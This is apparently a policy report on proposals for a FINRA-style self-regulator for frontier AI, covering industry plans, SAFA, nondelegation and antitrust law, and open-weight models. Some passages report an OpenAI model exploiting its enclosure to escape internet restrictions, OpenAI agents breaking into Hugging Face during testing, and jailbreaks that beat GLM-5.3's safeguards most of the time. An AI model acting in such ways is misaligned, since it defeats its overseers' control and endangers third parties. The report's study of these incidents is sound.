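| What it checks | Safety procedures first, technical standards later | Dangerous abilities, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards | Safety tests and audits from training to use, including internal models | Four catastrophic risks, with a second opinion from an independent evaluator |
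| Who can stop a release | Nobody, as far as the plan specifies | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | The SRO, by failing a model; the agency can suspend one already released | The agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Who pays | Industry | Mostly industry | Providers of computing power, through a levy | Developers, with pooled or government funding as options |

The membership tests would cover different firms. Anthropic's plan would cover a developer that has trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and earns $800 million a year from AI, but Google's and Thomas's initial thresholds would not. Google's and Thomas's thresholds would cover a start-up that has used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $100 million and spends $600 million on research, but Anthropic's plan would not. Hassabis would use each model's test scores, regardless of the company's size. Thomas wanted the supervising agency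 to set the threshold because existing members would gain from setting it in their own favor.

The plans also differ in what triggers oversight. Google's attestation and Hassabis's tests apply when a developer is about to release a model, so they would not cover a powerful model kept for the developer's own research. Thomas would require internal models to pass the tests too. Anthropic would require regular reports on the riskier internal models, and OpenAI would have outside assessors examine highly capable ones. The app-based brokers showed that firms can do a great deal between the events that trigger a rule.

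The case for stopping releases in advance rests on the kind of harm involved. FINRA mostly penalizes firms after the fact, but Thomas argued in April that an AI catastrophe might be irreversible and mostly impossible to compensate. A developer might reply that FINRA's own advance approvals held back crypto firms for years. Both concerns are reasonable. Proposals for short review periods with published tests try to address them, but these proposals depend on an evaluator with enough staff to finish on time.

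In April, Thomas proposed member fees and one board seat per company. By July he preferred elected industry seats, outnumbered by independent governors. He also wanted to replace the fees with a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would make it harder for one developer to threaten the budget. It would not completely separate developers from the companies paying the levy, because Google is both a frontier developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power.

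He also wanted the supervising agency to be able to request a rule by a deadline, and to write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. The SEC already has the power to write rules for SROs, yet FINRA still has no rule on app design. A deadline puts pressure on the SRO only if the agency is prepared to write the rule itself.

### The Treasury-backed plan

On July 17 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The sources said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. One source said President Trump had not yet reviewed it. On the record, a White House official said only that the administration was considering multiple proposals (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog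 to Vet Top AI Models*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026).

Government interventions had increased demand for a settled process. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a new model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive. The Treasury plan would have given the AI companies, and the Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled hacking, a larger role in setting standards. Bloomberg could not establish which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

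The SEC looked like an odd choice for a technology regulator, but it has the longest experience of overseeing SROs. It is not the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them, contrary to Fortune's (2026) explanation of the choice. The CFTC supervises the NFA, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a private body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. Thomas pointed out that the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and security-clearance arrangements to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

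Six days after Bloomberg's report, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA, but they did not.

### Why the federal version stalled

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article relaying a September 24 report by the technology publication The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

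*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays the same report but emphasizes that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against the companies' own standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", which made a new regulator unlikely for the time being.

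Congress could, in principle, have acted without him. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. But Congress moved slowly on AI before the November midterm elections, and by early December 2026 it had passed neither that draft nor any other law regulating frontier models.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

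On September 15 OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other reported details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

According to those people, the companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the plan as having no government oversight. SAFA would therefore not be an SRO in the sense that FINRA and the NFA are, because no agency would approve its rules or review its penalties. It would be closer to the stock exchanges before 1934, whose rules were a contract among members.

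This is very different from what the companies proposed in June. Google's FARO would have worked under a federal agency that held a final veto. OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must decide the rules, and Anthropic wanted an agency that could punish developers. The companies may see SAFA as a temporary measure, and the White House had reportedly asked them to start on their own. Japan's crypto exchanges also agreed to regulate themselves before the government recognized their association. But they were already registered with the FSA, which could shut them down, and no American agency has licensed frontier developers in that way.

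SAFA would reportedly have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outside parties before developers release their models
- setting standards for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. 李 reports that some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex testing and wanted SAFA to add to its work, but that the two bodies' roles might overlap.

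The reports do not explain what SAFA could do to a developer that ignored its standards. Without a law behind it, a private body can publish a bad result, withhold a certificate or end a membership, but it cannot stop a release or impose a fine on a company that has not agreed to pay one. The reports also do not say who would fund SAFA. If the three founders shared the cost equally, each would provide a third of the budget. The SEC was worried by this kind of dependence on a few large members in 2004.

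The working group had discussed candidates to lead SAFA, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar and the former Trump adviser Sriram Krishnan. For scientific adviser it had considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates, so being considered does not mean that a person had agreed to serve.

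The group did not expect SAFA's first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These developers could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA would write. The companies had not settled how membership would work. The first standards would therefore probably suit SAFA's three founding companies, as the financial SROs' first rules suited their founding members.

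Companies outside the group had already objected to the idea. In mid-September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organization, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

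As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have announced a charter, a chief executive or a list of members, though the earlier of the two reported launch dates is weeks away.

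## The legal power to bind firms that did not found the body

A developer that dislikes SAFA's standards can decline to join, or join and later leave. Until 1983, securities brokers could also stay out of the NASD and have the SEC supervise them directly, according to the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023). The SEC set these brokers' qualifications and charged them fees. A frontier developer that stays out of SAFA has no federal regulator to answer to instead.

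### Trading firms that stayed outside FINRA

An exemption that the SEC created in 1965 survived the 1983 change. It covered brokers that belonged to an exchange, held no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere. In 1976 the SEC stopped counting income from trades that a firm made for its own account through another registered broker toward that limit. This removed the limit for proprietary trading firms, which trade only with their own money. At the time, such a firm typically worked on the floor of one exchange and traded elsewhere only as a sideline.

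High-frequency trading firms later met the same conditions. In April 2023, 64 brokers belonged to an exchange but not to FINRA. They traded about $405 billion of listed shares off exchanges that month, or 5.6% of the market total, and one firm accounted for more than half of that $405 billion. Seven such firms also traded over $6 trillion of US government bonds in 2022. Those bonds trade entirely off exchanges, so no SRO directly supervised that business.

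The SEC proposed narrowing the exemption in March 2015 and again in July 2022, and adopted the change in 2023. It gave firms until September 6, 2024 to comply, more than nine years after the first proposal. Opponents argued that the exchanges already supervised these firms and that FINRA membership would cost too much. The SEC replied that FINRA could not decide for itself when to examine or investigate a nonmember firm.

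An AI law would also have to define who must join, and that definition could likewise go out of date unnoticed. Thomas would let the supervising agency designate individual developers that had clearly arranged their business to avoid the rules. This would be quicker than rewriting an exemption, but it would also let the agency single out a company it dislikes.

### The agency must have the final say

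Congress can make firms join a private body, but under the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation, that body may help regulate them only if a government agency supervises it and keeps the final decision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two cases about coal.

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and the mine workers negotiated wages and hours that then bound smaller producers too. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules had business interests opposed to those of the firms they bound. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

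A statute that made SAFA's standards binding on every developer, with no agency in between, would look much like the 1936 law. SAFA as reported avoids this problem only because it would have no government power.

The doctrine requires fairly little of the agency when it approves rules. In 2025 the Court considered the role of a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund for telephone and internet service. The company estimates the fund's costs, and the commission sets what carriers must pay. Challengers complained that the commission merely rubber-stamped the figures. The Court upheld the arrangement because nothing the company recommended could bind anyone until the commission approved it, however readily the commission did so. On that reasoning, an agency could lawfully approve an AI testing standard on the day it arrived, even though such an approval would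 provide almost no supervision.

### Alpine and the power to expel

Enforcement has caused SROs more trouble. After ordering Alpine Securities to stop the conduct described earlier, FINRA concluded that the firm was disobeying and opened a fast-track case to expel it. On November 22, 2024, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held 2 to 1 that letting the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). Expulsion would have ended Alpine's business with the public, so a later victory at the SEC might have come too late.

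Notice & Comment's *Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings* explains that the court left open whether FINRA as a whole exercises too much government power. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the Trump administration had opposed Alpine's petition without defending FINRA's structure, arguing only that the case was at too early a stage to be a good test.

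In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. She relied on the SEC's power to change any FINRA rule and review FINRA's penalties. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that FINRA had by then changed its rules so that it could not expel a member without SEC review.

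Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, told the magazine that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record that FINRA compiled with fewer safeguards than a court would provide. He has an interest in saying so, but an agency hearing an appeal over a failed AI safety test would likewise depend on the SRO's own results unless it had the staff and computers to repeat the test.

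### The horseracing cases

A newer SRO, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, is a private corporation that Congress empowered in 2020 to propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to help enforce them. Appeals courts have mostly accepted its rulemaking role because the rules need the FTC's approval, but they disagree about its enforcement role.

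On June 11, the Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the Authority for the third time. The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue in federal court without asking the FTC. The FTC can reverse a penalty, but the penalty applies in the meantime unless the FTC or an administrative judge suspends it. The court added that a firm facing enforcement might settle before the FTC saw the case.

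The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, had upheld the law in December 2025. It reasoned that the government can review any penalty, and that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before bringing a case. Because the challengers were attacking the whole law, they also faced the demanding test of showing that no application of it could be valid.

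Petitions for Supreme Court review of both cases were pending in September 2026. The federal government asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. In the Sixth Circuit case, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) describes the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC. The administration defending this horseracing SRO had also considered one for AI.

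Congress could act before the answer is known by requiring an AI SRO to get the agency's permission before fining or suing anyone. That would meet the Fifth Circuit's main complaint, but it would add a step to every case.

### Lawful but slower

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, centers his argument on that problem. In the abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he grants that there is a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government knows less about AI than the developers do and its procedures are slow. But he thinks advocates underrate the constitutional barriers. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that a private body under loose government control exercises public power without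 answering to the public, while one under tight control acquires the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Hassabis's plan would update safety tests as often as every quarter, while the SEC may take up to 240 days to decide on a FINRA rule. An AI agency that took that long could still be considering one set of tests when the SRO filed the next two.

The delay in approving rules, though, comes from the agency's procedures and staffing, not from the Constitution. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision allows quick approval, and Congress could set short deadlines or let the agency approve a method for updating tests instead of approving each update.

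The dilemma is harder to resolve when an SRO wants to block a model. A block that takes effect before the agency reviews it resembles the expulsion that the D.C. Circuit stopped. If the developer may release the model during the review, the harm may occur before the agency decides. Frazier suggests fixed deadlines for review and, perhaps, release under interim safeguards during an appeal. A court might also treat a two-week delay more leniently than an expulsion, because a delay postpones a product without closing a business, but no court has had to decide that about an AI model.

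His main remedy is for Congress to charter several private evaluation bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in its subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. The private bodies could test, audit and recommend. An agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a developer or stop a release, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

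This plan has a stronger legal basis than a single powerful SRO. It is less convincing as a way to save time, because one general-purpose model might need a separate review for each kind of risk. No existing agency is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its testers. Frazier concedes that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so he wants a common minimum.

Thomas keeps a single SRO but would put it under the same supervision. The agency would have to approve every rule. A developer that lost a case could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency and then to a federal court. Thomas would also let the agency enforce the rules itself, because he thinks exclusive enforcement by the SRO would raise nondelegation problems. To stop the agency from taking over the SRO's work, he would limit the subjects on which the agency could edit rules and require it to give reasons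 that a court could review.

That design fits the reasoning of Judge Howell and the Sixth Circuit. It might not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, since the SRO could still examine developers and impose lighter sanctions before the agency became involved.

### Who appoints the regulators

Agency approval and a right of appeal do not answer another constitutional objection, based on the Appointments Clause. The clause requires that officers who exercise significant federal power be appointed by the president with the Senate's consent or, for lower-ranking officers, in another way that Congress has authorized. A week after Thomas published his design, Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group that favors free markets, argued in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, pointing out that nobody there who examines firms,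 enforces securities law or writes rules holds office in this way. The foundation had made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit in July, in a brief asking it to cancel penalties that began with a FINRA hearing officer.

Berry (2026) took the same position for the Cato Institute on December 3 in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the Court's docket, lists a petition from Gulf Coast Racing that raises this question about the horseracing Authority.

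Howell rejected it for FINRA. The clause applies only to the government, and she considered FINRA private, partly because its predecessor had begun in 1939 without government intervention. An AI SRO might not have that kind of history. Some courts treat a corporation as part of the government if Congress created it by statute, for a public purpose, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. One legal advantage of starting with something like SAFA is that a body developers had founded and run for some years before Congress recognized it would have a better claim to be private. The timing matters too, and Gulf Coast stresses in its petition that the horseracing Authority was incorporated only weeks before the law that empowered it.

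Morgan objects to what Thomas likes most about an SRO, its independence. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas wants a board whose members only the board can remove. Morgan thinks such a board would exercise the president's powers outside the president's control. Congress could fix this by having the president or a department head appoint the directors, but the board would then lose much of its independence.

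### Antitrust law and the excluded rival

A standards body without statutory authority does not raise these constitutional questions, but it is subject to antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A joint decision to shut out a rival is a classic violation.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the leading case about an SRO, the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver's firms in Dallas, which were not members, without giving him notice, reasons or a hearing. The 1934 act let the exchange regulate its members' dealings but gave it no general immunity from antitrust law, and nothing in the act required it to cut off an outsider without a hearing. At the time, the SEC could not review such decisions. SROs had a much better defense after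 Congress enlarged the SEC's role in 1975, because courts are more willing to excuse conduct that an agency actively supervises.

An AI body could face the same problem. Suppose SAFA refuses a certificate to a small developer. The founders have probably done little wrong if each customer decides for itself whether that matters. But if the founders agree that Google's cloud business will not host uncertified models, the developer has a case much like Silver's. Published criteria and a fair hearing would reduce the legal risk but not remove it. They would offer less protection for an agreement among rivals to slow development, because such an agreement restricts competition directly.

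Thomas proposes two ways around the problem. Congress could write an exception into antitrust law for safety coordination, much as the Maloney Act did for over-the-counter brokers. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and protect them from antitrust claims. Developers could form an early version of the SRO under such an agreement and submit its testing guidelines to CAISI. The government could then require compliance from any company that wanted federal contracts. This would put real pressure only on developers that sell to the government.

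The table sets out what each arrangement could do to a developer that refused to take part.

| Arrangement | What could happen to the developer | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private body with no statute, such as SAFA | The body publishes criticism or withholds a certificate | Antitrust claims if members jointly shut the developer out |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The same, and the government may refuse to buy its models | Protection covers only what the agreement covers |
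| Statutory SRO, as Thomas proposes | It is bound anyway; the SRO can fail its models, and the agency can fine it or suspend them | Private nondelegation and the Appointments Clause |
| Separate evaluators, as Frazier proposes | Evaluators report on its models, and an agency decides whether to stop a release | Fewer constitutional problems, but possibly several reviews |

A statutory exemption without compulsory membership would protect the body from lawsuits but leave developers free to ignore it. In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbying firm's chief AI officer, proposes starting with a voluntary body, building its ability to test models, and only then asking Congress to make membership compulsory. The compulsory regime would expire after five years unless lawmakers renewed it. An expiry date is useful only if the trial produces enough evidence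 for lawmakers to judge it, and the SEC's trial of crypto-only brokers did not.

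## Which AI developers would be the unfamiliar members, and whether the financial methods would work on them

A law could compel every frontier developer to join one body, but that body's rules would then have to fit businesses unlike those of its founders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run similar businesses. They are large American companies that keep the weights (parameters) of their best models private and run the models on computers they own or rent. Customers can only send requests and read the answers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The founders sometimes release weights too, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

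A closed developer can monitor for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model, because every request passes through its own system. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these powers in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and notes that a developer permanently loses them when it publishes the weights.

SAFA's planned standards suit companies that have these powers and have already made public safety commitments. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts ranked Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C) first, second and third among nine developers. They urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. A standard for carrying out existing commitments would require little of those four. The experts also criticized all three founders for weakening or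 dropping earlier pledges to pause development.

### Five kinds of newcomer

Open-weight developers are the founders' closest rivals. They include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). On September 1, 2026, closed models held the top four places on an index of general ability and open models held the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Duties to monitor use and withdraw a model depend on the developer running it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it themselves. American crypto brokers had a similar problem proving control of assets under the SEC's custody rule, but they still held a key to those assets, whereas an open-weight developer gives up control on purpose.

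Foreign developers can avoid a rule that applies only to companies doing business in the United States. A Chinese company can post weights on a website without any American office, staff or customers. Offshore currency dealers and FTX's main exchange were out of reach of American SROs for much the same reason. Foreign firms do accept supervision when they want American customers. About half of the swap dealers that accepted it were based abroad. But Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, points out that a government building a model for its own military would not care about distributing it in the United States.

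Thomas would bind foreign developers without giving them votes or board seats, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances required to test models' hacking or biological abilities. He compares them with foreign companies that list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. In the long run he favors an idea from Google's white paper that each country test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. In September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reported, but calling for oversight falls well short of accepting one another's tests.

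Some developers may use their strongest models only internally, so a rule triggered by release would never apply. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post an experiment's results. OpenAI had cut it off from the wider internet, but the model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its enclosure so it could post the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's use, built new safeguards and published an account of the incident. The closest precedent is the proprietary trading firms that stayed outside FINRA because they had no customers. Here, the unfamiliar business belongs to a founding member, so the self-regulator would have to deal with it even if it admitted no new members.

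Makers of specialized biology models may fall below any threshold that measures size or general ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and similar tools generally take far less computing power to train than a frontier model. Thomas notes that only a handful of models on the market exceed his initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Specialized tools remain important in biology, although biologists now report using general language models almost as much, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The financial precedent is the crowdfunding portal, which has a short rulebook. But Congress had made portals safer with simple bans, and no simple ban would work for a biology model, because the ability that helps design a drug may also help design a toxin.

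Firms that build agents on other companies' models don't train frontier models themselves, so a membership test based on training would miss them. They still decide which tools an agent can use, how much it can spend and when a person must approve its actions. They resemble the telemarketers that the NFA made currency dealers answerable for. A self-regulator could similarly require closed developers to check the firms that build on their models and cut off the careless ones. This would not work with open weights, because the developer may not know who has built on them.

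### GLM-5.3 under rules for closed models

A rulebook written for the founding members might require developers to have their models tested by outsiders before release, monitor their use, report serious incidents, and withdraw any model that proves dangerous. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, shows how far an open-weight developer could comply with these rules.

Z.ai could submit a model for testing before releasing its weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German news site, reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. It published them two weeks later. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified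 such a delay on safety grounds. Outside testers could have assessed the model during those two weeks. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, twenty days after the weights became public.

A better rule for open weights, though, would require testers to remove the safeguards first and judge the release on what the model can do without them. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training comes with the weights, and AISI warns that anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple ways around the model's safeguards, tried by Anthropic's researchers in simulated tests, worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded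 models.

Z.ai can monitor use of its own service but not of downloaded copies, so a substitute rule would require companies that host the model for others to monitor its use. The rule would still miss anyone who runs a private copy. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which KIberblick calls a brutal hurdle. That requirement would stop most hobbyists, but not a criminal group that can rent a large server.

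Z.ai could report incidents on its own service. It would hear about misuse elsewhere only if a victim, a host or a security company traced the harm to GLM-5.3 and told it, so the duty to report would have to cover hosts too. A self-regulator could still require Z.ai to report what it did learn, including new ways around the model's safeguards.

Z.ai cannot comply with the duty to withdraw the model, because it can close its own service and delete the download page but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A replacement rule could require large hosts to stop offering the model within a fixed time. It could also require developers to offer a dangerous model only through their own service for some months before publishing the weights, to give testers and defenders time to work. Anthropic did something similar with its closed Mythos Preview model, giving it first to trusted defenders,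 who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The decision whether to publish the weights at all would still have to be right the first time, because publication cannot be undone.

### Making the deployer responsible

Thomas proposes regulating whoever deploys an open-weight model in the United States, since its developer may have no reason to comply. The supervising agency would keep a public registry of models that had passed its tests, and the public would pay for the testing. A company could deploy only a registered model and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. If a model failed, someone could resubmit it with a proposed fix and pay for the new test.

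Thomas's plan gives American law somebody to regulate, because much open-weight use goes through hosting companies. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day in August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That was twice the volume on OpenAI's developer interface at the end of March. Examining a dozen such hosts would cover a great deal of activity. The plan also avoids banning open weights, an idea that Washington debated and rejected this summer, according to Mozilla.

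But it works best on the people least likely to cause a catastrophe. Thomas concedes that rules will cover business use better than individual use, but argues that business accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That may be true of accidents, but a hacker planning an attack can run the model on a private server without attesting to anything. The NFA's duty on currency dealers had the same limit.

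The registry would also have trouble keeping up with altered models. Anyone can fine-tune open weights, and doing so even for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals. The agency would have to either test thousands of variants or rely on deployers to know whether their changes had made a model more dangerous. Both would be hard for an agency like CAISI, whose director resigned in July after about three months.

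If only deployers had duties, the developer would owe nothing before it published the weights, even though no one can stop the model from spreading after that. For a developer with American staff, such as Meta, there is no good reason to give up a direct duty to test before release. Deployer duties make more sense when the developer is foreign and American law cannot compel it.

### Months against years

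These rules would have to appear before open-weight models gained the abilities they were meant to control. Estimates of how long that takes depend on what the researcher measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag in general ability by counting back to the day a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

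For cyber skills, AISI's July results put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores used for this estimate come from only a few tests.

A gap measured this way grows every day until the next open-weight release, so the gap on the day of release is a better guide to how long a regulator has. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. The table compares these gaps with how long financial regulators took.

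| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models at release (Raschka) | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models on cyber tests (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Amazon Ergo behind closed models at release (Raschka) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed models on cyber tests, in October (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Coincheck theft to the Japanese association's first rules | 9 months |
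| FINRA's rule process at its longest, without drafting | 11 months |
| First warning to first tailored rule, American crypto firms | 2.8 years |
| First warning to first tailored rule, currency dealers | 3 years |

Even the fastest response by a financial self-regulator took longer than open-weight models now take to catch up with closed ones. A regulator that started writing a rule when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would probably finish after people could download an open-weight model with the same ability.

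The comparison is harsher than it has to be. A regulator that tests closed models before release gets its warning earlier than the public does, and Raschka notes that labs may reach a given score privately before releasing anything. Each new model also doesn't need a new rule. The supervising agency could approve a general rule in advance, such as a ban on publishing the weights of any model that passes certain hacking tests, and the SRO could then update only the tests. Japan's association worked roughly this way, applying a standing procedure to each new token. But the general rule would have to exist first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in December no American body had a binding rule for open weights. The White House's voluntary testing framework also left out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,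 it didn’t*.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a late rule would do. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and that the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a hacker with such an attack must still lure people to a malicious website. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by that view but admitted he was nervous.

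Open weights have also helped defenders. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and said the safeguards on American models had got in the way. A rule that kept open-weight models off the market would have deprived Hugging Face of its best available tool.

### Financial tools and AI harms

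Finance has six main tools for supervising firms: capital, deposits, examinations, licenses for individuals, repayment and expulsion. All of them work best when the harm is a sum of money that a firm owes to its own customers. A cyberattack, a biological attack or an AI system that escapes its developer's control would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the developer, and money could not make up for some of the harm.

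Capital requirements depend on knowing roughly how much a firm could owe. A currency dealer could add up its customers' positions every day, but an AI developer cannot add up the losses from attacks that strangers have not yet attempted. Suppose a regulator required enough capital to cover a $10 billion cyberattack. Google could comply, but a start-up with $500 million could not, however careful it was. Capital would help somewhat after a cyberattack with measurable losses but hardly at all after a pandemic. It would not stop a model that had escaped its developer's control, though a firm with money at stake might take more care.

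Required deposits in retail forex limited how large a bet a customer could place. AI developers can limit exposure in a similar way. A closed developer could cap how much hacking work an unidentified customer can request, which would slow an attack that takes thousands of attempts. Limits on an agent's spending, computing power and permissions would reduce the damage if it went out of control. Such limits would help less with biological weapons, because an attacker may need only one good answer. They also do not bind anyone with a private copy of the weights.

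Examinations transfer best, because an examiner can look for all three dangers before any harm occurs. Tests can measure hacking and biological skills, and the records of an internal model can show attempts to get around its limits, as they did at OpenAI. But an AI examiner would handle more dangerous information than FINRA's examiners do. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that no FINRA examination has produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, and that a body with early access to every lab's models would become a prime target for spies. It also warns that a certificate issued on one day means little for a system that keeps changing. Outside testers get access only at each company's discretion, usually one release at a time, while FINRA can examine its members whenever it chooses.

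Licensing individuals could also help, although harm from an AI release is more likely to come from a company's collective decision or a stranger's misuse than from one dishonest employee. Thomas would have each developer appoint safety officers, who might need an SRO license to sign off on a model's tests. An officer who risked losing a portable license would have a reason to refuse if an executive asked them to approve a bad result. That could help against all three dangers, but only inside companies that the SRO can license.

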